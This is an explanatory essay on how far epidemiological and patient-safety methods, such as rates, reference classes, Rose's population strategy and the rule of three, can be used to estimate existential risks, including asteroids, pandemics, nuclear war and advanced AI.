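# Applying patient-safety and public-health risk analysis to existential risk: what transfers and what does not

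## How health risks are measured, and what existential risks lack

US hospitals count certain bloodstream infections every month and send the totals to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC's *Bloodstream Infection Event* (2026) requires even a unit that finds none to tick a box marked "Report No Events". Existential catastrophes cannot be tracked this way because one could happen only once, and human extinction would leave nobody to record it.

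An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future, such as a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover. The definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) uses it in a review of possible causes, including asteroid impacts, pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Patient safety is the discipline of preventing harm to patients from medical care. Public health works on the health of whole populations, through measures such as vaccination and clean water. Both fields rely on epidemiology, the study of how often disease and injury occur in a population, in whom, and why. They have decades of practice in measuring and reducing risk. Whether their methods can also be used to study existential risk depends on what those methods assume.

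### How a rate is built

The basic measure in epidemiology is the rate, which is the number of events divided by the population at risk over some period. The population at risk consists of the people, procedures or years in which the event could have occurred. For example, hospitals report to the CDC infections from central lines, which are catheters whose tips lie in or near the heart or in one of the great vessels. A patient without a central line cannot get a central-line infection, so staff count only the patients who have at least one line. They count at the same time each day, and each patient counted adds one "central line day" to the denominator. The rate is infections divided by central line days, multiplied by 1,000.

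Suppose an intensive care unit has, on average, 12 patients with central lines. A 30-day month gives 360 line days, and a single infection in that month makes a rate of 2.8 per 1,000. If the next month brings no infections, the rate drops to zero, though nothing about the unit need have changed. Over a full year the unit accumulates 4,380 line days. Five infections in that time give 1.1 per 1,000, a figure steady enough to set beside other units or beside the following year. (Months of zeros carry information too, since they limit how high the true rate can plausibly be; statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three.)

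The CDC estimates that about 18,100 central-line infections occur each year in American intensive care units and wards, and more than 38,000 facilities send data to its surveillance network. The agency also divides the number of infections it observes by the number a statistical model predicts. According to the CDC's *2024 National and State Healthcare-Associated Infections Progress Report*, that ratio fell by 9% in acute care hospitals between 2023 and 2024. The CDC does not calculate the ratio where the model predicts fewer than one infection, because the result would be too imprecise. Human extinction would fail the same test, since the expected number of extinctions in any century is presumably below one.

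A base rate is how often an event has occurred in a defined population at risk. To apply one to a new case, an analyst has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases to compare it with. For a newborn with a central line, the class might be all patients with lines, all newborns with lines, or newborns with lines and a similar birth weight. The CDC sorts newborns into five weight groups because the risk differs between them. Each reference class gives a different base rate, and an analyst cannot tell from the data alone which is right.

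The numerator can also be uncertain. *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England* found 247 avoidable harms in 11,020 patient-years, or 2,241 per 100,000 patient-years. That rate assumes that the records the doctors did not read contained no harm. The study's potential maximum is 3,412 per 100,000 patient-years.

### How the scale of medical harm became known

A laboratory can confirm a bloodstream infection, but medical harm in general is harder to count because somebody has to decide what caused it. An adverse event is harm to a patient caused by care rather than by the underlying illness. Some adverse events are unavoidable, such as an allergic reaction to a drug in a patient with no history of allergy. Others result from error, and researchers call these preventable. A near miss is an error or failure that could have caused serious harm but did not, as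 when a nurse notices a tenfold overdose before giving it.

The best-known figures come from two studies in which reviewers read hospital records. The Harvard Medical Practice Study reviewed about 30,000 records from 51 hospitals in New York State for 1984. It found adverse events in 3.7% of admissions, and 13.6% of those events led to death. A second study reviewed 15,000 discharges from Colorado and Utah in 1992 and found adverse events in 2.9% of admissions, with 6.6% of those events leading to death. *To Err is Human* (2000), a report by the Institute of Medicine, attributed 58% of the adverse events in New York and 53% of those in Colorado and Utah to error. It extrapolated from the two studies to the 33.6 million hospital admissions in the United States in 1997, and concluded that medical error killed at least 44,000 and perhaps 98,000 Americans in hospital each year. Even the lower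 number exceeded deaths from motor vehicle accidents.

The upper figure is easy to reproduce:

33.6 million × 0.037 × 0.136 × 0.58 ≈ 98,000

The same multiplication with the Colorado and Utah percentages gives about 34,000, so the figure of 44,000 must rest on some further step. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* (2000) confirmed the share of admissions with an adverse event from the cited studies, but could not confirm the number of deaths. This was because the original studies had not defined a preventable adverse event, and nobody had formally assessed how reliably doctors could recognise one.

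Troyen Brennan, one of the New York investigators, made a similar complaint. Parsi (2004), in an article also called *To Err is Human*, quotes Brennan's statement that the doctors reading the records had never judged whether errors caused the injuries. Leape, another investigator on that study, defended the range in *Institute of Medicine Medical Error Figures Are Not Exaggerated*. Leape conceded that reviewers who know a patient died are inclined to blame the care, which raises the count. But many errors are never recorded, which lowers it, and Leape thought this effect was larger. Leape also denied that most of the victims were about to die anyway. Among the deaths involving negligence, error was a major factor in 86% and tipped the balance in someone already severely ill in only 14%.

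Later estimates were even higher. In 2016, Makary and Daniel averaged four earlier figures to estimate 251,454 deaths a year. *Estimating deaths due to medical error* (Shojania and Dixon-Woods, 2016) criticizes this estimate. Three of the four figures were based on a combined 35 deaths, in studies that were designed to measure harm and gave no method for deciding what killed a patient. The fourth implied that more than half of all deaths in American hospitals were preventable. Studies in which doctors review actual deaths and judge whether better care would have prevented each one give far lower numbers. The largest that Shojania and Dixon-Woods cite found that 3.6% of deaths were probably avoidable, which would mean about 25,000 a year in the United States. A later meta-analysis, *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (2020), pooled eight studies covering 12,503 deaths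 and found a rate of 3.1%, or about 22,000 deaths a year. Only about 7,150 of those would be patients with more than three months to live.

The lower figures deserve more trust because they come from studies designed to answer the question, though reviewers miss some fatal misdiagnoses because few American hospitals perform many autopsies. Even so, competent people's estimates differed tenfold for an event that happens thousands of times a year in institutions that keep detailed records.

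A recent estimate of harm short of death comes from *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (2023), for which nurses and doctors reviewed 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. They found at least one adverse event in 23.6% of admissions, a preventable event in 6.8%, and a preventable event that was serious or worse in 1.0%. The older New York study, which found a rate of 3.7%, used narrower criteria, as the trade publication Fierce Healthcare noted, so the gap between the two doesn't show that care became six times worse. A fairer comparison comes from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), whose staff measured harm among hospital patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, in October 2008 and October 2018. *Adverse Events in Hospitals* reports rates of 27% for 2008 and 25% for 2018.

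### Four conditions

All this work, including the quarrels, depends on four conditions.

1. The event recurs. Central-line infections happen often enough for the CDC to detect a change of 9% in a single year.
2. The population at risk is defined. Somebody can say how many admissions or line days there were. The Institute of Medicine warned that voluntary incident reports show what kinds of error occur but not how often, because the denominator is generally unknown.
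3. Past and future cases are comparable. This can fail even within medicine. Reviewers for *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events* described an Australian study with an incidence about five times that of the Utah and Colorado study, under the same definition of an adverse event. Part of the gap probably came from a lower threshold for blaming the care and from differences in record-keeping.
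4. Someone survives to learn and correct. By the Institute of Medicine's account, deaths from anaesthesia fell from two per 10,000 anaesthetics in the early 1980s to about one per 200,000–300,000 by the end of the century, as clinicians studied their mishaps and improved monitoring and guidelines.

Condition 4 fails by definition for extinction. It also fails for existential catastrophes that leave survivors, who might learn what went wrong but could not correct the loss, because such a loss is permanent. People can learn from smaller disasters beforehand, but how much they can learn depends on the other three conditions, which vary with the hazard.

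| Hazard | 1. Recurrence | 2. Population at risk | 3. Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Impacts recur, large ones very rarely | Defined: years of Earth's history, or known asteroids | Good for impacts, doubtful for their effects on modern society |
| Pandemics | Natural ones recur, far below extinction | Roughly defined for natural disease | Poor for engineered pathogens |
| Nuclear war | No large exchange has occurred | Disputable: years, crises or weapons | Weak, as arsenals and alliances change |
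| Advanced AI | No catastrophe of this kind has occurred | No agreed unit | Weak, as the systems themselves change |

Asteroids come closest to the hospital case. Astronomers have traced the paths of 95% of those more than a kilometre across, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for an impact of that size in the coming century. But an impact would not necessarily cause extinction, and scholars disagree about whether some people would survive even an object like the ten-kilometre one that struck 66 million years ago. Seth Baum writes in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* that an analyst of any such risk needs both the probability of the event and the probability that it would be severe enough to count as an existential catastrophe. Past data may supply the first probability but not the second, because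 the most severe catastrophes have never happened.

Pandemics have a long historical record. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, and by one estimate epidemics brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins nonetheless know of no credible account of a natural pandemic being the primary cause of extinction. Engineered pathogens are the greater worry. Condition 3 fails for them, most clearly for "mirror bacteria", which have no past outbreak in their reference class. These hypothetical organisms would be built from mirror-image molecules and might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants.

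Nuclear weapons have been used in war only twice, both times in 1945, and those bombings provide little evidence about an exchange between states that now hold about 12,500 warheads. Researchers have to model the consequences, and their results differ. One team estimates that a war between Russia and the United States would kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke dimmed the sun. Another team predicts much less soot and a milder outcome. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think direct extinction is unlikely in either case.

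Advanced AI satisfies the conditions least well. The scenario most directly tied to extinction, in which people lose control of a system that plans better than they do, has no precedent. It is also unclear whether to count years, models trained, or hours of use as the population at risk. Smaller failures of AI systems do recur, but people disagree about whether they belong in the same class as the catastrophe.

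### Frequency and degree of belief

A probability can be a long-run frequency or a degree of belief. The infection rate of a hospital unit estimates a long-run frequency, the share of occasions on which an event happens over a very large number of occasions. A claim that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction expresses a degree of belief, which is how strongly a person expects something, given what that person knows, on a scale from 0 to 1. It cannot be a long-run frequency because there is no long series of Earths in which to count extinctions. Both kinds of probability are written the same way and obey the same arithmetic.

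Medicine routinely uses frequencies as degrees of belief about single events. A surgeon who tells a patient that an operation carries a 2% risk of death has taken the death rate in a reference class of similar patients and adopted it as a degree of belief about this one. Frequencies can therefore inform risk estimates even for events that can happen only once. For existential risks, however, the reference class is empty or holds only cases whose similarity is open to argument.

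A probability alone doesn't show how weak the knowledge behind it is. Sujan (2018), in *Safety Management in High-Risk Industries*, gives the example of an automatic braking system for trains. Engineers can assign a probability of failure even if the design is radically new and they have tested it only in a laboratory. Sujan suggests recording the assumptions and the strength of the evidence separately.

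Figures for existential risk need the same care. The 1 in 120,000 probability of a large asteroid impact is calculated from orbits observed in a survey of the sky. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% probability to extinction or an equally bad outcome from advanced AI. Although 10% is 12,000 times 1 in 120,000, that ratio doesn't measure how much more dangerous AI is than asteroids, because the asteroid figure is for an impact rather than extinction, and the AI figure is an opinion rather than a calculation from observations. Governments may still have to weigh the two hazards against each other, and for that they need degrees of belief about the same outcome over the same period, along with the evidence for each.

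## Risk to a person and risk to a population

An infection rate describes a hospital unit, but a doctor who quotes it to a patient is using it to describe that person's risk. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, argued that explaining why one person falls ill while a neighbour stays well is different from explaining why a disease is as common as it is in a population. Public health planners still use that distinction to decide whom to protect and how. But Rose had in mind heart disease and cancer, which kill people one at a time, whereas extinction would kill everyone together.

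### Causes of cases and causes of rates

Comparisons within a population miss a cause that reaches everyone equally, because such a cause cannot explain who falls ill. Rose gave the example of a country where everybody smoked 20 cigarettes a day. A researcher who compared lung cancer patients with healthy people there would find no difference in their smoking. The two groups would differ only in how susceptible they were, so the researcher would conclude that lung cancer is a genetic disease, even though smoking was the reason the country had so much of it.

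Among middle-aged London civil servants, some men have higher blood pressure than others, mostly for genetic reasons, and the same is true among Kenyan nomads. But the whole London distribution is higher. A study confined to London might fully explain why some men there have higher pressure than others and still not explain why hypertension is common in London and absent among the nomads. To find out why a disease is common in a population, Rose advised comparing that population with others, or with itself at different times. Researchers in Scotland, for instance, saw no relation between soft drinking water and deaths from heart disease, because all Scottish water is soft. They found one when they compared towns across the United Kingdom.

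Michael Marmot cites a long study of British civil servants in *Economic and social determinants of disease*. Age, smoking and job grade together explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in lung cancer mortality, since most smokers die of something else. Yet 95% of the men who died of lung cancer were smokers.

### The high-risk strategy and the population strategy

Each question has its own form of prevention. A high-risk strategy is to find the people most likely to fall ill and treat them, as when doctors screen for high blood pressure and prescribe tablets. A population strategy is to lower everyone's risk a little, for example by reducing the salt in ordinary food.

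Doctors and patients tend to prefer the first approach. In one trial, Rose and colleagues screened about 20,000 civil servants, picked out some 1,500 smokers at especially high risk of heart or lung disease, and counselled half of them. Many gave up smoking, and Rose thought this was because they knew they had a particular reason to. But doctors are bad at predicting which individuals will fall ill. In a British heart disease project, 2% of the men had both the usual risk factors and early signs of heart disease. Within five years, 22% of that group had a heart attack, but they accounted for only 12% of all the attacks.

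The arithmetic behind this is easiest to see in Rose's figures for Down's syndrome, which becomes more likely as mothers get older. Out of 100,000 births, about 78,000 were to mothers under 30 and 1,000 to mothers of 40 or over:

Under 30: 78,000 births × 0.7 per 1,000 ≈ 55 cases

40 and over: 1,000 births × 14 per 1,000 ≈ 14 cases

The older mothers faced 20 times the risk, but the younger mothers had four times as many cases because they were far more numerous. A programme aimed only at the older group would miss most cases. By the same logic, Rose calculated that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 millimetres of mercury would prevent about 30% of the deaths attributable to blood pressure.

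*Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, a comparison of ways to reduce smoking, notes that the high-risk strategy can be more efficient than the population strategy when most cases arise among people at high risk. Which strategy works better depends on how the risk is spread and how much each measure can reduce it.

Population strategies also have a motivational problem, which Rose called the prevention paradox. A measure that greatly benefits a population may benefit each participant very little. Most people who wear a seat belt on a given day would have arrived safely without it.

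Small benefits to each person also leave little room for side effects. In a trial, the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, although fatal complications occurred in only about one patient per 1,000 each year. Rose therefore treated removing a harmful exposure, such as tobacco smoke, differently from adding a protective one, such as a drug. People who propose adding a protective exposure should have to show that it is safe. *Combating Disease Mongering* (2006) criticizes Rose's followers for taking up the idea of shifting the whole curve but forgetting these warnings.

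### When everyone shares the risk

All of this concerns people whose deaths are more or less independent of each other. Suppose each of the world's 8 billion people has a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying from some cause each year. If the risks are independent, about 800,000 people die of it each year, and that number varies very little by chance. Its standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year is from the average, is the square root of 800,000, or roughly 900 deaths.

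If the risk is shared, nobody dies in 9,999 years out of 10,000, and everybody dies in the remaining one.

| | Independent risks | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's annual risk | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Deaths in almost any given year | 797,000 to 803,000 | 0 |
| Chance of a century without deaths | Effectively none | 99% |
| Survivors of the worst year | Nearly everyone | Nobody |

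An individual's risk and an expected death toll show only what is in the first two rows, which are the same for both risks. But the risks differ greatly in what people can learn from the deaths they observe. If the independent risk rose by just 1%, statisticians would notice the 8,000 additional deaths within a year. If the shared risk rose tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, there would still be a 90% chance of a century with no deaths at all.

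The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman makes the same contrast on a smaller scale in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016). One hazard kills 50 anonymous people a year across a country. Another has a one-in-ten chance of killing all 5,000 people in a neighbourhood at some point in a decade. Both have an expected toll of 50 deaths a year, but Sandman thinks the public would probably accept the first and certainly not the second.

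Extinction differs further because it also prevents all later generations, whereas the rest of humanity carries on after 800,000 independent deaths. People dispute whether this puts extinction in a category of its own. Beckstead (2015) points out in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* that a catastrophe killing hundreds of millions of people is much more likely than outright extinction, with the possible exception of risks from AI. Civilisation would probably recover from such a catastrophe, but nobody understands the causes of progress well enough to be sure. If the smaller catastrophe were 20 times as likely as extinction and carried a 5% chance that civilisation never recovered, the two would contribute equally to existential risk. These numbers are only illustrative, but this possibility is why the analysis should also include partly shared risks, which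 leave survivors.

### What survives of Rose's theory

The case for small reductions spread over everyone also holds when the risk is shared. If a safeguard cuts the risk in the example by a tenth, each person's annual risk falls by 1 in 100,000 and expected deaths fall by 80,000 a year, as they would if the risks were independent.

The prevention paradox changes form, however. A seat belt law saves a few people's lives and does nothing for most, whereas a safeguard against extinction benefits either everybody or nobody. No group bears the burden of a benefit that goes to others, at least among people alive at the time, so the safeguard should in principle be easier to agree on. But its success is invisible. Rose remarked that preventive medicine has few grateful patients because success is a non-event, but a vaccination programme can at least publish a falling number of cases. A programme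 that halved a shared risk of 1 in 10,000 would almost certainly look the same as one that did nothing. Its costs and side effects would recur and could be counted, so a version of the clofibrate problem could arise in which the benefit is never visible.

The high-risk strategy mostly fails, because when a risk threatens everyone there are no especially vulnerable people to find and treat. A partial exception is a catastrophe that would spare people in remote or well-supplied places. Protecting a few thousand of them could prevent extinction while barely changing the average person's chance of dying. This reverses Rose's usual result, in which treating a small group does little for the population. Such protection would not help against a hazard that reached those places too.

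Finding causes is harder still. Everyone lives under the threat of nuclear war, just as everyone smokes in Rose's nation, but researchers can't compare humanity with another population because there isn't one. They can still compare different periods, but humanity has survived all of them so far.

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying less drastic harms from AI using a distinction from air pollution research. Ambient exposure is the concentration of a pollutant in the shared air, and personal exposure is what an individual takes in. For AI, personal exposure means choosing to use a system, such as a chatbot that gives health advice. Ambient exposure covers AI that affects people whether or not they use it, as when an insurer uses it to decide a claim or a hospital uses it to rank emergency patients.

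The distinction matters for study design. In a survey of 1,163 American adults, 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, but the other 43% were not an unexposed comparison group, because other people's use can affect them too, for example by changing what an algorithm shows them. Parikh and colleagues suggest measuring ambient effects when a government passes a law or a company changes its safety filters, so that researchers can compare results before and after the change. They acknowledge that the analogy with pollution is limited because AI can also improve health.

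Their proposal addresses recurring outcomes such as depression, not extinction, but part of it still transfers. The danger that people lose control of an advanced AI system is ambient, because someone who refuses to use AI is no safer from it, and advice to individual users would do little to reduce it. But no before-and-after comparison could measure how much a regulation had lowered that danger, because the event would have occurred zero times in both periods.

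### The people who create the risk

Everyone shares the risk of nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI catastrophe, so there is no high-risk group of victims. But these disasters would begin with particular governments, laboratories or companies, some of which create more danger than others. Rose's distribution could describe these actors instead of the people they endanger. This extends the theory by analogy. Rose did not propose it, and no data support it.

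Suppose ten laboratories each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of releasing a pathogen that would end civilisation, and 5,000 others each have a 1 in a million chance. The ten produce a combined annual risk of about 0.1%, and the 5,000 produce about 0.5%. Closing the ten most dangerous laboratories would remove one-sixth of the total risk, which is less than a safety standard that halved the risk at every laboratory would remove. If there were only 500 of the safer laboratories, the ten would account for two-thirds of the total, and closing them would remove more risk than the standard.

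So the choice of strategy would depend on how concentrated the danger is, as it does in medicine. Nine states have nuclear weapons, which favours close attention to each of them. Dangerous biological techniques may spread to thousands of laboratories, in which case a standard for all laboratories looks better. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, which favours a high-risk strategy, but that would change if many others learned to build equally dangerous systems.

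Rose also noticed that people find it hard to behave differently from their peers. Advice to drink less has little effect on a man whose workplace encourages heavy drinking. Competing states and companies have a similar problem, since one that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. That is an argument for rules that bind all of them, even when a few create most of the risk.

The analogy has weak points. Doctors learn who is at high risk by following people until some fall ill. Analysts cannot rank laboratories this way, because no laboratory has caused an existential catastrophe, so they would need other evidence, such as smaller accidents. Actors also respond to one another, unlike patients' blood pressures, so a precaution by one state may reassure or alarm another. The most dangerous actor may be the least willing to change. *The High-benefit Approach* (2025) makes the corresponding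 point about medicine, that the patients at highest risk are not always the ones treatment helps.

### Whether a tiny reduction is worth having

Population strategies compete for money with the treatment of people who are already dying. In *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks*, Kelleher (2013) considers whether prevention counts for less because it benefits each person so little. Suppose 300 million people each have a 2 in 10 million chance of dying from a disease, and some measure halves that chance. Each person's risk falls by 1 in 10 million, about the risk an average American accepts on an average car trip, and 30 fewer people die in total.

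The ethicist Tony Hope defended prevention with a story about a trapped miner. With 100 rescuers, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. With 100,000 rescuers, the chance falls to 1 in 10,000. Anyone willing to help would rather join the larger party, but about ten of its members will die to save one miner, compared with an expected 0.1 deaths in the smaller party. Looking only at individual risk thus leads people to choose the option with far more deaths. Kelleher finds the story incomplete because the rescuers take on a new danger, whereas a health service that pays for treatment instead of prevention leaves people with a danger they already had, and many moral views treat harming people as worse than failing to help them.

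The main opposing argument is that people in great danger have a stronger claim to help. The philosopher Norman Daniels imagines a case with only five tablets. Alice will die unless she gets all five, while five other people each have a one in five chance of dying and need one tablet each. The expected loss is one life either way, but Daniels would save Alice because her risk is concentrated. Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler object that one of the five is just as real a person as Alice and will later be just as ill as she is now.

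Kelleher agrees with Daniels that Alice has the stronger claim but denies that this settles what to do. He considers two automated firing squads, only one of which can be stopped. The first will shoot its single prisoner, and the second will shoot one of 1,000 prisoners, chosen at random. The lone prisoner has by far the strongest individual claim, but Kelleher sees no reason to prefer stopping the first squad. If he is right, risks of this kind should not be judged by comparing individual claims one against one, and prevention should not count for less just because it works through tiny reductions in each person's risk. Kelleher admits that much of his case rests on this intuition, though the views of Daniels and of Brock and Wikler also favour prevention when it saves more lives.

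The firing-squad example represents a shared risk if the second gun instead has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 1,000 prisoners and otherwise kills nobody. The expected number of deaths is still one, but stopping this gun will almost certainly save no one, while stopping the other certainly saves a life. Brock and Wikler's reply no longer works, because there will probably be no future victim to compare with the present one. Kelleher's account fits this case better, since it bases a person's claim on the risk beforehand and not on what happens later. That account is enough to show that a small reduction in a shared risk has value. Whether it has as much value as a certain rescue depends on how to weigh a small chance of saving many people against the certainty of saving one, which the original example does not test.

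### Extinction risk stated as a personal risk

A shared risk gives each person some probability of death, so writers have tried to make extinction vivid by comparing it with ordinary dangers. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016), made the best-known comparison. The report cited the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, as suggesting a 0.1% annual chance of human extinction. If that estimate was correct, according to the report, a typical person was over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash.

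*The Atlantic* built an article around the comparison, and Geier (2016), in *Don't Worry About Car Crashes*, repeated it for *Fortune*. An American's chance of dying in a car crash was 1 in 9,395 a year, or 1 in 120 over a lifetime. The chance of extinction over a century came from compounding the annual figure:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The arithmetic is correct, but a century is longer than most lives. The figure of 1 in 120 implies a lifetime of 78 years, over which an annual risk of 0.1% comes to 7.5%, about nine times the risk from cars. Salil Mehta (2016), in *Atrocious Math Mars Atlantic "Mass Extinction" Article*, rightly objected to this mismatch but then used it to reduce the annual rate, which doesn't depend on how long anyone lives.

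The 0.1% was a much bigger problem. Stern assumed this figure because he needed a reason to give the welfare of future people slightly less weight, and the only one that seemed ethically acceptable was that they might never exist. The Stern Review was explicit about this, according to an article from the IEET, a technology-ethics institute. After a critic explained the mistake on Tumblr, the Global Priorities Project, which produced the 2016 report, published a correction and asked *The Atlantic* to change its text. Sandman noticed that the magazine's correction then misstated the figure as a ".01 chance", which is ten times too high.

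Sandman thought the group's broader point still stood: people take precautions against unlikely car crashes, so they might also take some against unlikely catastrophes. That argument doesn't depend on the ratio, but the difference between the two kinds of risk is a problem for it. An annual risk of 1 in 9,395 means car crashes kill roughly 34,000 Americans a year, and any driver can name ways to reduce the danger. Sandman observes that many people believe they can do nothing about extinction, and that telling them the risk is larger won't change their minds.

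A pseudonymous 23-year-old man in Britain posted a second calculation on an internet forum to argue that AI risk is a concern for people alive today, whatever one thinks about future generations. He combined one published forecast of when AI might match human abilities in general with the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of a 7.9% chance of existential catastrophe if that happens. The result was a 3.7% chance of dying from AI within 30 years. According to UK actuarial tables, which give the probability of death at each age, the chance of dying from anything else was 5.3%. AI therefore made up 3.7 ÷ (3.7 + 5.3), or 41%, of the total risk of dying young.

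Readers objected to placing these numbers side by side. Actuaries calculate their figures from actual deaths, while the AI figure is a prediction about something that has never happened. One critic wanted error bounds. If the AI figure could be ten times too high or too low, its share of the total could be anywhere from 6% to 87%.

The author replied that the actuarial figure was less reliable than it looked, because it depended on death rates staying the same for 30 years, with no medical breakthroughs, major wars or severe pandemics. The author also argued that an uncertain estimate is not necessarily too high, and that governments need to compare the danger of nuclear war with everyday risks even though one of the numbers is speculative. The author then asked what error bounds around a probability would mean, given that the probability already expresses uncertainty.

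The author is right that one can compare two degrees of belief about the same outcome. But the author also claimed that AI was by far the most likely single cause of death, because no other cause accounts for more than a quarter of deaths. A quarter of 5.3% is 1.3%, so the claim holds if the AI risk is 3.7% but fails if it is 0.37%. The critic's range therefore matters to the conclusion. The outcomes also differed slightly, since Carlsmith estimated the chance of humanity permanently losing power to AI, which need not kill everyone. The author conceded that the inputs might well lean high, because the people who make such estimates tend to be worried already, but thought them too low and would have replaced Carlsmith's 7.9% with 25%. The author also conceded that looking only at deaths within 30 years made AI's share larger.

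Even with perfect inputs, both comparisons would describe only the risk to an individual. The young man has the same reason to fear a 3.7% risk whether he would die alone or with everyone else. But a government has to plan both for the nearly certain loss of 5.3% of his generation over 30 years and for a catastrophe that would kill everyone but may not happen.

### Risk per century and risk for all time

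A person's exposure to a risk ends with their lifetime, but humanity could last for millions of years, so its cumulative risk depends heavily on the period considered. Although the catastrophe can happen only once, humanity is exposed to the risk in every period until then. If the risk in each period is r, the cumulative risk over N periods is 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ. At Stern's rate of 0.1% a year, humanity would have less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving for another 10,000 years.

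Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that confusing the two measures makes small reductions in existential risk look far more valuable than they are. Nick Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Reducing the risk by one-millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million lives.

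That multiplication requires a 10⁻⁸ reduction in the cumulative risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving those ten million centuries, the risk in each century must be below about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad gives 1.6, which is a small error.) Prominent estimates for the present century are between 15% and 20%, around 100,000 times higher. The required reduction is therefore much larger than it sounds, and most of it would have to occur in centuries that nobody alive can influence.

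If the risk stays at 20% in every century and humanity survives this one, it can expect to last about five centuries in all, counting this one, with a billion lives in each. A project that lowers the risk by 10⁻⁸ in this century alone is then worth 10⁻⁸ × 5 billion, or 50 lives, instead of 100 million.

Thorstad's second correction is to account for other risks. A patient saved from a heart attack at 55 may die of cancer at 85, and humanity, if it escapes one catastrophe, is still exposed to others. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that a $250 billion programme to reduce biological risk by 1% could cost as little as 12.5 cents per year of life saved, assuming that humanity would otherwise last a million years. Thorstad adds a total existential risk of 20% per century, which raises the cost to $50, or to $250 if the programme reduces biological risk only in this century. By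 comparison, good global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the risk stays high. Some philosophers believe that humanity is passing through a dangerous period, after which the risk will fall permanently to almost nothing. If they are right, surviving this century would secure most of the long future, and Bostrom's estimate of 100 million lives would be roughly correct.

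## What can be inferred from a catastrophe that has never happened

Thorstad had to assume a risk per century because humanity has never gone extinct, and a count of zero does not directly give a rate. Doctors face a smaller version of this problem when a new operation has not yet killed anyone. They cannot conclude that it never will, but they can calculate how high the risk of death could be before a record of no deaths would be surprising.

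### The rule of three

Suppose a surgeon has performed n operations without a death. If each operation kills the patient with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n survivals in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p is the value at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

In 1983, Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the "rule of three" for doctors. If an event has not occurred in n trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its risk is about 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 operations without a death, the limit on the risk of death is therefore 1%. If the risk were higher, fewer than one in 20 series of 300 operations would be free of deaths. People often misread the limit as a 95% chance that the risk is below 1%.

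Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to use the rule, which is accurate once n exceeds about 30. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limit on the risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

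Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example was a contrast agent, a substance that makes organs show up on a scan. The standard agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors gave a new one to 167 patients and saw no reactions. The rule puts the upper limit on the new agent's risk at 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the risk of the old agent. Even if the two were equally dangerous, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. To be 95% confident that the new agent was no worse, doctors would need about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

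*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, by Quigley, Revie and Dawson, proposes 2/(5n) as a best estimate of the risk after n patients have been treated without harm. For 100 patients, the estimate is 0.4%, while the upper limit is 3%. The paper recommends the formula for comparing treatments, but the formula can make weak evidence look decisive. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital with a 0.4% complication rate for feeding tubes changes its procedure and then inserts 125 tubes without complications. The formula gives 0.32%, which the paper takes as a sign of improvement. But if the change had done nothing, the hospital would have had a 61% chance of seeing no complications in those 125 insertions.

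### Two hundred thousand years of survival

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, applied the same reasoning to the human species. Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and each of those years resembles an operation that the patient survived. The paper assumes that natural hazards cause extinction at a constant rate μ per year. The probability of surviving for t years is then e^(−μt), which is the continuous version of (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 5%, as a surgeon would, gives:

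e^(−200,000μ) = 0.05

μ ≈ 3/200,000 ≈ 1 in 67,000 per year

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used two other thresholds. Their looser bound is the extinction rate that would make humanity's survival a tenth as likely as a near-zero rate would. They have "modest confidence" in it. Their stricter bound uses one-millionth instead of a tenth, and they call it nearly certain. The 3 in the medical rule becomes 2.3 for the looser bound and 13.8 for the stricter one.

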